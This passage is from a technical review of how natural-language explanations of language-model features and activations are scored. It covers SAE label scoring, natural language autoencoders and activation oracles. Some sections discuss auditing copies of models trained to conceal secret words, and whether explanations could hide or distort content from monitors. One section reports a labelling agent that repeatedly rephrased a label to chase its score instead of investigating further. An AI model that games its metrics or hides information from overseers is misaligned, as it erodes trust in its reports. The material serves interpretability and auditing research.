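|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 99% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 85% | 85% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

With random negatives, the broad label loses only 1 point, while the slightly too narrow label loses 15. A researcher who kept the higher-scoring label would keep the broad one.

The score of 99% is also a poor guide to how useful the label would be in practice. If the feature is active on 1 text in 1,000, and 2% of other texts contain "stop", the label would match about 2,100 of 100,000 texts, and only 100 of those, or about 5%, would activate the feature.

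EleutherAI recognised this problem from the start and called random negatives a weak test of precision, the share of the texts a label picks out that activate the feature. Researchers still use random negatives widely. Kim and colleagues do, and so does *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which uses ten for each feature.

### Harder negatives

One remedy is to choose negative examples that resemble the positive ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, noted that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and searched for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These sentences were more effective at exposing wrong explanations, and they revealed biases in existing methods for explaining features.

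Another remedy is to use texts that activate similar features as negatives. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, choosing features whose directions were close to the tested feature's. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 positives, 50 random negatives and up to 50 texts that activate a similar feature, and reports the results for this last group separately.

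McCann, who counted features that share a label, proposed a stricter version of detection called discrimination scoring. It compares each feature f with several features g that are active on many of the same texts. For each g, a judge rates how well f's label fits two texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher rating. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% against another plural-noun feature, even if it did well in ordinary detection. McCann did not run the test, which would cost about 32 times as much as ordinary detection with the suggested settings.

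A low score on these tests doesn't always mean that a better label exists. If an SAE has split one concept among several features, the texts that activate one feature may differ from those that activate another in ways no short label can capture. A label that names the concept would then be too broad to identify any one of the features, but as specific as a reader could use.

A third approach has a language model write new texts from the label and checks whether they activate the feature, which avoids having to choose negative examples. He et al. used this test to criticize the "web development" label. EleutherAI had earlier found that the new texts did not activate the feature for a significant fraction of its labels, though this may have been partly due to the model that wrote the texts.

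Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined this test with three others. Their first score, clarity, compares the feature's activations on texts written from the label with its activations on random texts. If P is the chance that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, the score is:

clarity = |2P − 1|

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts, comparing those that fit the label with those that don't. Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations occur only in texts that fit the label. The fourth score, faithfulness, measures whether strengthening or weakening the feature makes the model write more about the concept.

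One of their features activates on the phrase "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". Its clarity was low because sentences about belts mostly don't activate the feature. Its responsiveness and purity were high, probably because few of the other sampled texts mentioned a belt. Random negatives have the same weakness in detection. But another overly broad label had low responsiveness and purity, so none of the four scores measures breadth alone.

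Puri and colleagues also looked at neuron labels from an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. They compared the top 10% of labels by simulation score with the whole sample. Clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher in the top group, and purity was lower. Low purity can result from a broad label or from a neuron with several unrelated meanings. The comparison therefore shows that simulation scores miss serious faults, but not how many of those faults come from labels being too broad.

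### What a high score can hide

A label may get a high score even if the judge doesn't use it. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way researchers build the test texts can give away the answers. In fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2, correctly marked texts had 1.9 marks on average and incorrectly marked ones had 3.6. A simple rule based on the number of marks in a text and the number the software puts on an incorrect text was right 96.9% of the time, while the language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

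The judges don't seem to have used this clue, since the scores of the one judge Chen retested stayed about the same without it. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. But a fuzzing score of 84% is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the label can score 97%.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions or activation patterns were held at or near random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. A label can therefore score well without describing anything the SAE has learned about the model.

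### Careful human labels that scored badly

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared standard labels with more careful ones for the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The standard labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling and scoring features, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activations, state its limits, survive attempts to disprove it, mention any clear effect on the model's output and be short.

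By these standards, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were not sensitive enough, a category that includes both labels that are too narrow and labels that are too broad. Another seven described the input texts when the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens that end in "u". The remaining three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, when the better label was a more general one, temporal information in formal announcements of events.

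Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix such failures. The agent, also based on Haiku 4.5, could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a feature, look at weaker activations, and strengthen or suppress the feature to see how the model's output changed. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels using similar tools. The table shows the average scores on the 27 features that all three methods labelled.

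| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding score | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The experts had written their labels to meet the five standards, and Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them the best of the three sets. But the labels did little better than guessing on detection.

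One feature is active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label covered all three phrases and named the active token in each, but it scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. If half of the test texts activated the feature and the judge correctly rejected all the others, a score of 59% means that it recognised only 18% of the activating texts. The expert's label covers every text that Delphi's does, so the judge seems to have had trouble applying the more complicated label.

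Another expert label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne's manual tests supported it, but its detection score was 30.5%, well below chance. A third described a feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. It scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for a Delphi label that described only the input. Detection measures how well a label predicts which texts activate a feature, so a label about the feature's effect on the output is at a disadvantage even if it is true.

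The scores also influenced the agent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because such labels scored well. It rarely used the tool for changing a feature's strength, since the results didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tested four theories and then, without investigating further, rephrased its label 45 times trying to raise its score by 2%. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of label and keeping the highest-scoring one.

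### Whether the judge or the feature is at fault

These results may mean that the scoring penalizes precise explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A label that covers both needs qualifications, which may be hard for the judge to apply.

The other reading is that many features are too noisy for any short label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a label's score depends on both the label's quality and how interpretable the feature is. The agent's scores and Delphi's correlated at 0.81 across the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as a sign that the two wrote similar labels, but it could also mean that some features are easy for any method and others are hard. Broad labels also did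 not always score well. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% for another.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by the share of total activation that comes from the most common token. The table gives average scores, with the best label for each feature in the last column.

| Share from the most common token | Features | Human | Agent | Delphi | Best |
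|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as activations spread over more tokens, which supports the view that some features are harder to label. But noise in the features doesn't explain why the experts did so much worse than Delphi, because the gap is widest for the cleanest features, at 19.5 points, compared with 16.7 points for the most diffuse. Each of these groups has only five features, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

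The embedding score also suggests that the problem lay with the judge. It compares numerical representations of the label and the texts instead of asking a language model to judge them, and by this score the experts were only 1.6 points behind. Both readings therefore seem partly right, in that noisy features limit how well any label can score and the judge misapplies complicated labels even when the features are clean.

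The results don't show how the three sets would compare on harder negatives. The expert's label for "so far" might benefit from negatives that contain only "so" or only "far", but Delphi's would probably do well on those too. Asking people to apply the same labels would show more directly how much the judge contributes to the experts' lower scores.

### Scoring text by what it can rebuild

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use a different score, which doesn't require a judge to apply the text. If z is an NLA's description of an activation h, its second model, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild h from z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

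L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would get an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. The NLAs usually started at 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries written by Claude, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

This score penalises text that fits too many activations. The reconstructor's only input is the text, so its best estimate is the average of all the activations that would receive that text. Suppose there are four equally common activations, simplified to the single numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their average is 0, and their average squared distance from it is 5. If all four receive the same description, the best estimate is 0, so the FVE is 0. If the two negative ones share one description and the two positive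 ones share another, the best estimates are −2 and 2. Each activation is 1 away from its estimate, so L is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The FVE reaches 1 only if each activation has its own description.

So the training favours detail, but two broad descriptions already earn most of the score in this example. Something similar may happen in real NLAs. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The reconstruction stayed good when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but became much worse when the content words were masked, so most of the score appears to come from the general gist.

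The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that was present. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Even so, an NLA that gets the gist right can apparently change many details without lowering its score much.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the details to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves the stronger claim that no FVE, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the truth. For example, an NLA might always write "Paris" when it should write "London", and "London" when it should write "Paris". If the reconstructor learns to swap them back, the FVE doesn't change, but a person who reads the text will be wrong about both cities.

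The same study tested what readers could learn from NLAs for two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors (programs that compare possible accounts with the evidence) were good at telling which conversation an explanation came from, closing 58% to 74% of the gap between a baseline with shuffled evidence and a perfect score. Picking the true account of a conversation from similar accounts with one or two false details was harder. A language model that read the NLA's explanation closed only 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while one that read the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. The explanations were specific enough to identify a conversation but contained little that could show which details were true.

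### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a more basic problem than invented details is that a description can identify an activation without saying what it does in the model. In their hypothetical example, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of those words is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and neither would a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If either claim does change the reconstruction, the score improves when the reconstruction moves closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

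They contrast this with testing an explanation by intervening in the model, a kind of test that reconstruction doesn't include. In earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have had this effect.

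Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run several checks that bear on this objection. They first tested whether the two models might be using a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to matter, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. The explanations could still contain false claims, since a paraphrase or translation would repeat them.

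They also edited explanations to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

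A second experiment makes it less likely that the edits simply insert words. The model was asked for an odd number but told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering the model with the difference increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did.

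Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the model's choice in these experiments, but reply that the results don't show whether the activation represented a belief about rewards, the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain answers, since each could respond to the edit in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from observing the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. Deleting claims showed that true claims matter more to reconstruction than false ones, but this test covered only claims about the input text.

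The objection seems right about the score but weaker when auditors combine NLAs with interventions. An auditor can edit a claim and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, even without knowing whether the model has beliefs. Šekrst and Geld worry most about beliefs that nobody can observe, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of suspicion in NLA text became less common when they made test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld note that the same change would occur if the activation recorded only how artificial a prompt looked. To tell these apart, researchers would need an edit for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

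### Longer training can lower auditing scores

If reconstruction rewarded the information that auditors need, more training should keep improving the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more training generally did improve it on five tests, using NLAs for three Claude models. Bazzani and Mossing found a more mixed pattern with Qwen3-8B when they followed 12 training runs, three for each of four designs, over 500 iterations.

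Every score improved greatly in the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. They did not improve at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, or at revealing the age of a blog's author. They got worse on two other tests, even though their reconstructions were still improving. One was to identify which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a passage of prose came from. The other was to identify the technique Qwen had used to answer a mathematics problem without writing out any reasoning.

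Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the flat scores may be flat because the activations don't contain the relevant information. For the scores that fell, they suggest that the information is present but contributes little to reconstruction. An NLA has limited space, so it may replace a remark about how a problem is solved with something that helps more to reconstruct the activation.

Quoting the input is one way to do this. A version of the NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8. A quotation is specific and accurate, but an auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing from it. Copying did not lower this NLA's scores on the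 auditing tests much, so it was not yet a serious problem.

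## Whether contrast and better training make explanations specific without inventing detail

If the usual scores do little to discourage broad text, researchers need other ways to get specific explanations. Many have tried contrast, comparing one case with another so that the explanation leaves out whatever the two share. Others have changed how they train explainers. Either approach can add detail, but explainers can also add detail by guessing, so explanations need to become more accurate as they become more specific.

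### Subtracting a weaker model's preferences

Contrastive decoding chooses text by comparing two language models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the method looks for text that is much more probable under the expert than under the amateur. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the score is:

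log p_expert(y|x) − log p_amateur(y|x)

This has the same form as the PMI score from dialogue research. The two are identical if the same model is used as both expert and amateur, and the amateur is given only the end of the prompt. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the subtracted term a "generic signal".

In one example, the correct next word was "1961". The expert gave it a probability of only 0.1 and tended to repeat the earlier words "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", but subtraction put "1961" ahead of "Hawaii". It also put "NetMessage", which made no sense in the sentence, ahead of both. The expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the score depends only on their ratio, which is almost 40,000. Subtracting a prior can therefore promote rare text whether or not it is true.

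Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding a plausibility cutoff. At each step, they considered only words that satisfy:

p_expert(word) ≥ α × (probability of the expert's most likely word)

With α set to 0.1, a word had to be at least a tenth as likely as the expert's first choice. The cutoff also protects words that are obviously right. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score after subtraction is near zero, lower than the scores of many bad continuations. The cutoff removes those continuations and leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

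The method depends heavily on the cutoff. Without it, text from a version of GPT-2 never repeated itself, but its similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the cutoff was used, human judges chose the method's text 2.6 times as often as text from a standard form of sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

Applied to the made-up labels for the May feature, the same cutoff would remove "the student protests of May 1968" (probability 0.1%) and keep "the month of May" (3%). A cutoff of 0.2 would remove both. A false label such as "the month of March" would pass either cutoff if the explainer gave it 4%. The cutoff removes text to which the explainer gives a low probability, and low probability is only a rough guide to whether the text is false.

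There is also reason to doubt that an amateur model would help with labels. Li and colleagues tried the method on summaries, with a small summarisation model as the amateur, and the scores fell. The amateur's most likely summaries were already good, so there was little to gain by avoiding them. Writing a feature label is arguably closer to summarising than to writing the stories and articles on which the method did well.

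### Subtracting what a model would write without the evidence

An explainer has more use for a contrast between having the evidence and lacking it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, made this kind of comparison with a method called context-aware decoding. They ran one model twice, with and without a document c, and drew each word y of the answer to a question x from:

softmax[(1 + α) logit(y|c,x) − α logit(y|x)]

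Logits are the raw scores for each word, and softmax turns them into probabilities. In one example, the document said that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina had won, the model LLaMA still answered "Two". "Two" is also a likely answer without the document, so subtracting the logits computed without the document makes it less likely.

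The table shows some results for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. The second test used documents in which other researchers had replaced the answer with a random name. In the third, the model had instructions to end a proverb in an unusual way, as in "Better late than early".

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 76.8 | 87.8 |
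| Questions about altered documents | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| Proverbs with unusual endings | 25.8% | 50.6% |

Answers therefore depended more on the evidence and agreed with it more often. The exception was FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on the ordinary, unaltered questions. Subtracting a model's prior knowledge can do harm when that knowledge is correct, and FLAN-T5's accuracy on those questions fell from 81.8% to 80.3% in one size and from 85.5% to 82.5% in another.

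This formula has no cutoff, but it is less likely to choose absurd words because it also accounts for how likely each word is given the evidence. With α at 1, a word's weight is the square of its probability with the evidence, divided by its probability without the evidence. The figures for "NetMessage" would give a weight of about 0.0001, while a word with a probability of 0.1 given the evidence would have a weight of at least 0.01.

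That caution makes the method less specific. It ranks words as the dialogue researchers' score does with a penalty λ of α/(1 + α). For the summaries, α was 0.5, so λ is 1/3. For the other two tests, α was 1, so λ is 1/2. Both settings would choose "names of months" in the May example, because "the month of May" comes first only when λ is above about 0.56.

Researchers are still refining the method. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) aim to keep it from making answers worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes a factorized form of the contrast. Both papers concern answers that should follow a given context, not explanations of activations.

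### Labels for vision neurons

MILAN, a method for labelling neurons in image models, is the most direct use of PMI to describe a model's internals. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wanted precise labels, such as "patches of grass near animals" for a neuron that responds to grass only when animals are nearby. They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with masks showing the regions where it was active.

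They then asked three people per neuron to describe what the regions had in common, covering about 20,000 neurons from seven models. They used these descriptions to train one model to estimate p(d|E), the probability of a description d given a neuron's images E, and another to estimate p(d), how common the description is for neurons in general. MILAN scores descriptions by log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), the same way the dialogue researchers scored replies.

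Full PMI, with λ at 1, produced clumsy text because it penalised common words such as "the". The researchers therefore set λ to 0.2 and scored only the 50 candidates from a search for likely descriptions. Restricting the candidates works much like a plausibility cutoff.

Each test of MILAN left out one network, trained MILAN on the others, and compared its labels for the missing network with people's descriptions. The scores below measure how close the two are in meaning, and higher is better. ImageNet and Places are the image collections the networks were trained on.

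| Network | Plain likelihood | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.30 | 0.31 |

PMI did better on all four networks, by an average of about 0.05. If it had mostly added false details, its labels should have moved away from the human ones. But the measure doesn't separate specificity from truth, and MILAN still gave some false labels, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and some vague ones, such as "similar color patterns" for some unfamiliar concepts. The small penalty may partly explain the remaining vagueness, since "temporal language" would still rank first in the May example with λ at 0.2.

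*CoSy* (2024), a study of ways to evaluate neuron labels, notes that MILAN's need for a special set of human descriptions limits its use elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this requirement by running a language model with and without the evidence and comparing the probabilities it gives each label. They could then try MILAN's score on feature labels, though the rare-text problem would remain.

### Testing a label on near misses

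Experiments can also make a label more specific. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read ten texts that strongly activate a feature, propose four explanations and write new texts to test them. Their software ran each text through the subject model and measured the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepted, rejected or revised each explanation, or wrote another test.

Neuronpedia's method had labelled one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate the feature at all, and narrowed the label to "can't". SAGE also tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" on a Gemma-2-2B feature with a label about locks in computer programs. The feature stayed inactive, so the final label excludes everyday uses of "lock".

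Han and colleagues compared the two methods on four layers from each of three models, using GPT-5 for both. They first measured the share of texts written from a label that activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers, this share was 30% with Neuronpedia's method and 59% with SAGE. The largest gain, from 12% to 67%, was in the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B.

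A label can do well on this measure by naming only one of a feature's triggers, so the measure can't show whether SAGE's labels were too narrow. The second measure is a better test of that. A language model used each label to predict activations on other texts, and the average correlation between predicted and true activations rose from 0.64 to 0.71. If SAGE had often made labels too narrow, this correlation should have fallen. However, the sample was small, at ten features per layer.

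Some of the new labels are hard to use. One consists mainly of the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", followed by words that don't count, such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The label may be accurate, but it reads more like a list of test results than a concept.

SAGE also uses about 26,500 tokens per turn. One turn for each feature in an SAE with 16,384 features would take about 434 million tokens, and most features need several turns. Auditors could more easily run it on a few features that seem important, but they would have to choose those features from labels that take fewer tokens to produce and may be generic.

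### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Auditors often want to know what extra training has changed in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the same prompt to a model and to a copy with extra training, and subtracted the activations at the same token:

Δ = h_copy − h_original

Whatever the two models have in common should cancel out, leaving the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the effect of the training. The NLAs had learned to describe only whole activations, so the researchers first tested them on word analogies. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something close to the activation for "queen". Across four models, the NLAs named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers used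 activations from the words themselves. They almost never named the subtracted word.

The researchers then tested 20 copies of each model, with each copy trained to conceal a different secret word. They used ordinary prompts, such as a request for a trivia quiz. The NLAs named the secret word for most copies, usually from tokens that come before the user's prompt. An auditor could therefore find the word without writing a special prompt or waiting for the copy to reply.

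Two of the successes mean less than they seem to, because the NLAs often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever word the copy concealed. The answer "book" is specific, and correct for one copy, but it conveys almost nothing about that copy. Blasi Núñez and colleagues discovered this by comparing the text for different copies, and recommend that auditors do the same.

NLAs did less well on broader changes. For this test, the researchers used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that others had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An auditing agent read each tool's output and tried to work out what the training had changed, and a language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

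| Information available to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens, which combines several older methods | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five questions to the models, and no access to activations | 1.80 |

The NLA's text usually began by describing genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Nearly every description contained something like this, but only some mentioned the subject of the training, so the agent mistook the format for the main finding. Subtraction had removed what the two models shared, but not the NLA's tendency to describe genre and format.

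Further training made two of the NLAs more specific. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a bonus of 1 to the usual reconstruction reward whenever the text contained the secret word or the answer to an analogy. They trained on six of the secret words and tested on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the right secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen's NLA, which mostly named each wrong word less than 2% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B's NLA, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

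For Qwen, the extra detail was mostly correct, but its NLA became less likely to use words such as "hint" or "secret", which would show an auditor that the copy was concealing something. Such words became 9 percentage points less common on average and 56 points less common at one token position. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that NLA text is so short that one finding can leave no room for another.

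The bonus also requires researchers to know the right answer during training. Reconstruction alone doesn't check individual claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which tries to reduce false claims about activations, also notes this weakness.

### Better questions for activation oracles

Training on questions that the activations can answer can also encourage detail. Bauer and colleagues thought that LatentQA, the question-and-answer dataset used to train the original activation oracle, was poorly suited to this. Its questions require details that activations often don't preserve, and they concern the user's prompt instead of the model's own reasoning. The dataset was also generated by o1, which was outdated by then.

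For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split Qwen3-8B's written reasoning into two parts and wrote questions about the second part that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its words. For instance, if the first part ended just before Qwen checked a sum, one question might be how Qwen was going to check it.

The researchers also trained the oracle to predict nearby words in text that Qwen had written, instead of in web pages. They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they added these to the oracle's own activations. The table shows the results on AObench, their set of tests for oracles, with scores adjusted so that guessing gets 0.

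| Training method | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with text written by Qwen | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

With all the changes, the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Most of this gain came from the new questions and the additional layers, with the new questions alone accounting for about a third of it.

The score for avoiding false claims fell at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute the drop to the new questions, which taught the oracle to make more specific claims that are easier to catch when false. The score then rose with each later change, from 68.8% to 84.6%. In a separate comparison of strengths, adding the activations more strongly raised the score from 79% to 85%. False claims also decreased roughly linearly as the oracle was given activations from more tokens.

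These results suggest that specificity and truth can improve together, but the second score measures more than truth. It averages four tests: whether a description is obviously wrong, and whether the oracle can identify the type of problem, detect missing information and predict a hidden number. Better performance on the last two could raise the average even if the oracle invented as many details as before.

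Bauer and colleagues call the oracle's capability gains marginal and say it still hallucinates frequently. In an early experiment, they trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well. They don't consider this strong evidence, but if the result holds up, a good reader of the transcript might often be able to give the new oracle's more specific answers.

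Bauer and colleagues also tried to reward good answers directly. DPO often reduced the oracle to a narrow range of replies. They then used reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The judge's criteria included whether an answer was specific, whether it was clearly wrong, and whether it changed when the activations came from a different context. This raised some scores and lowered others. They think the main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

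### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

Feature labels depend less on a judge because researchers can test them on the subject model. He and colleagues used such tests to train SAEExplainer, which labels a feature from its direction alone. They first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote six labels for each of several thousand new features, and another language model wrote four texts to fit each label. A label's score was the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts.

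For each feature, the researchers paired the highest-scoring label with one that usually scored at least 15% lower, and used DPO to make the better label more likely. They then repeated the process with labels from the improved explainer. The table gives results for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 features that the explainer had not seen.

| Measure | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
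|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from the label that strongly activate the feature | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Labels whose texts activate the feature more than unrelated texts do | 49.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Labels that a judge can match to the feature's effect on output | 69.3% | 71.7% | 76.0% |

The new labels were also easier to tell apart. Among pairs of features with very different directions, 3.74% had unusually similar labels, compared with 15.92% for the default labels and 6.66% for Claude's.

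Three people then used the labels to decide which of two texts activated a feature. The two texts were similar in meaning, as in the harder forms of detection scoring. The participants chose correctly for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with the default ones. The extra detail therefore helped people separate real cases from near misses, though the advantage over Claude was only three features.

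When training makes a label more specific, the added detail can be wrong at first. After the first stage of training, the explainer described one feature as "HTML tags and their attributes". After the first round of DPO, it named a more specific tag, the opening tag for a table footnote, but none of the texts written from that label strongly activated the feature. After the second round, it named the tags for superscript, and all of the texts written from the new label strongly activated the feature.

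However, a label can earn a high reward despite inventing or omitting details. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "May". The label "May weddings" would score well because texts about May weddings contain that word, even though the detail about weddings is invented. If another feature is active on both "May" and "June", a label that mentions only May could also get the maximum score.

Broad labels can also succeed by chance. If the four texts for "names of months" each mention one month at random, there is a 29% chance that at least one mentions May. The reward therefore discourages broad labels on average but does little to discourage overly narrow ones.

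He and colleagues found a sign of this when they varied the number of candidate labels. With ten candidates instead of two, texts written from the labels activated the features more reliably, but the labels described the features' effects on the model's output less well. They concluded that training for the highest activation makes labels capture less of a feature's broader meaning, and chose six candidates as a compromise.

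### The cost in coverage

Researchers can also raise the accuracy of specific explanations by discarding doubtful ones. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of cases.

Out of every 1,000 cases, about 466 single answers would be right and 534 wrong. The consensus rule would keep 194 answers, about 183 right and 11 wrong. It would remove nearly all the errors, but also about 60% of the correct answers. A lower threshold would keep more correct answers and more errors.

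The rule is attractive because it needs no further training, and agreement is informative in other tests too. Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement among 20 answers gave the best calibrated confidence for free-text answers, and they needed only five secret words with known answers to tune it. But checking for agreement can't catch an error that an explainer makes every time. If an NLA mentions "book" for every model, the rule could accept "book" for all of them. It could also accept "the number 10" from the oracle that gave that answer to different sums.

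Checking whether different tools agree might catch such habits, but keeping only what they agree on would probably leave little text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared an oracle's answers to one general request with an NLA's explanations of the same activations, and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts.

Training can also reduce coverage, in a way that is harder to notice. Meng and colleagues trained their explainer, SAEVerbalizer, only on labels that a language model rated as specific, well supported and based on a coherent pattern. On new features that met the same standard, its labels agreed with the reference labels 52.3% of the time for an early layer of Gemma-3-27B, but only 5.5% of the time for a late layer of the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. These tests left out features with no clear pattern, which made up most of the sample that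 Meng and colleagues checked by hand. An explainer trained only on specific labels would probably write specific labels for those features too.

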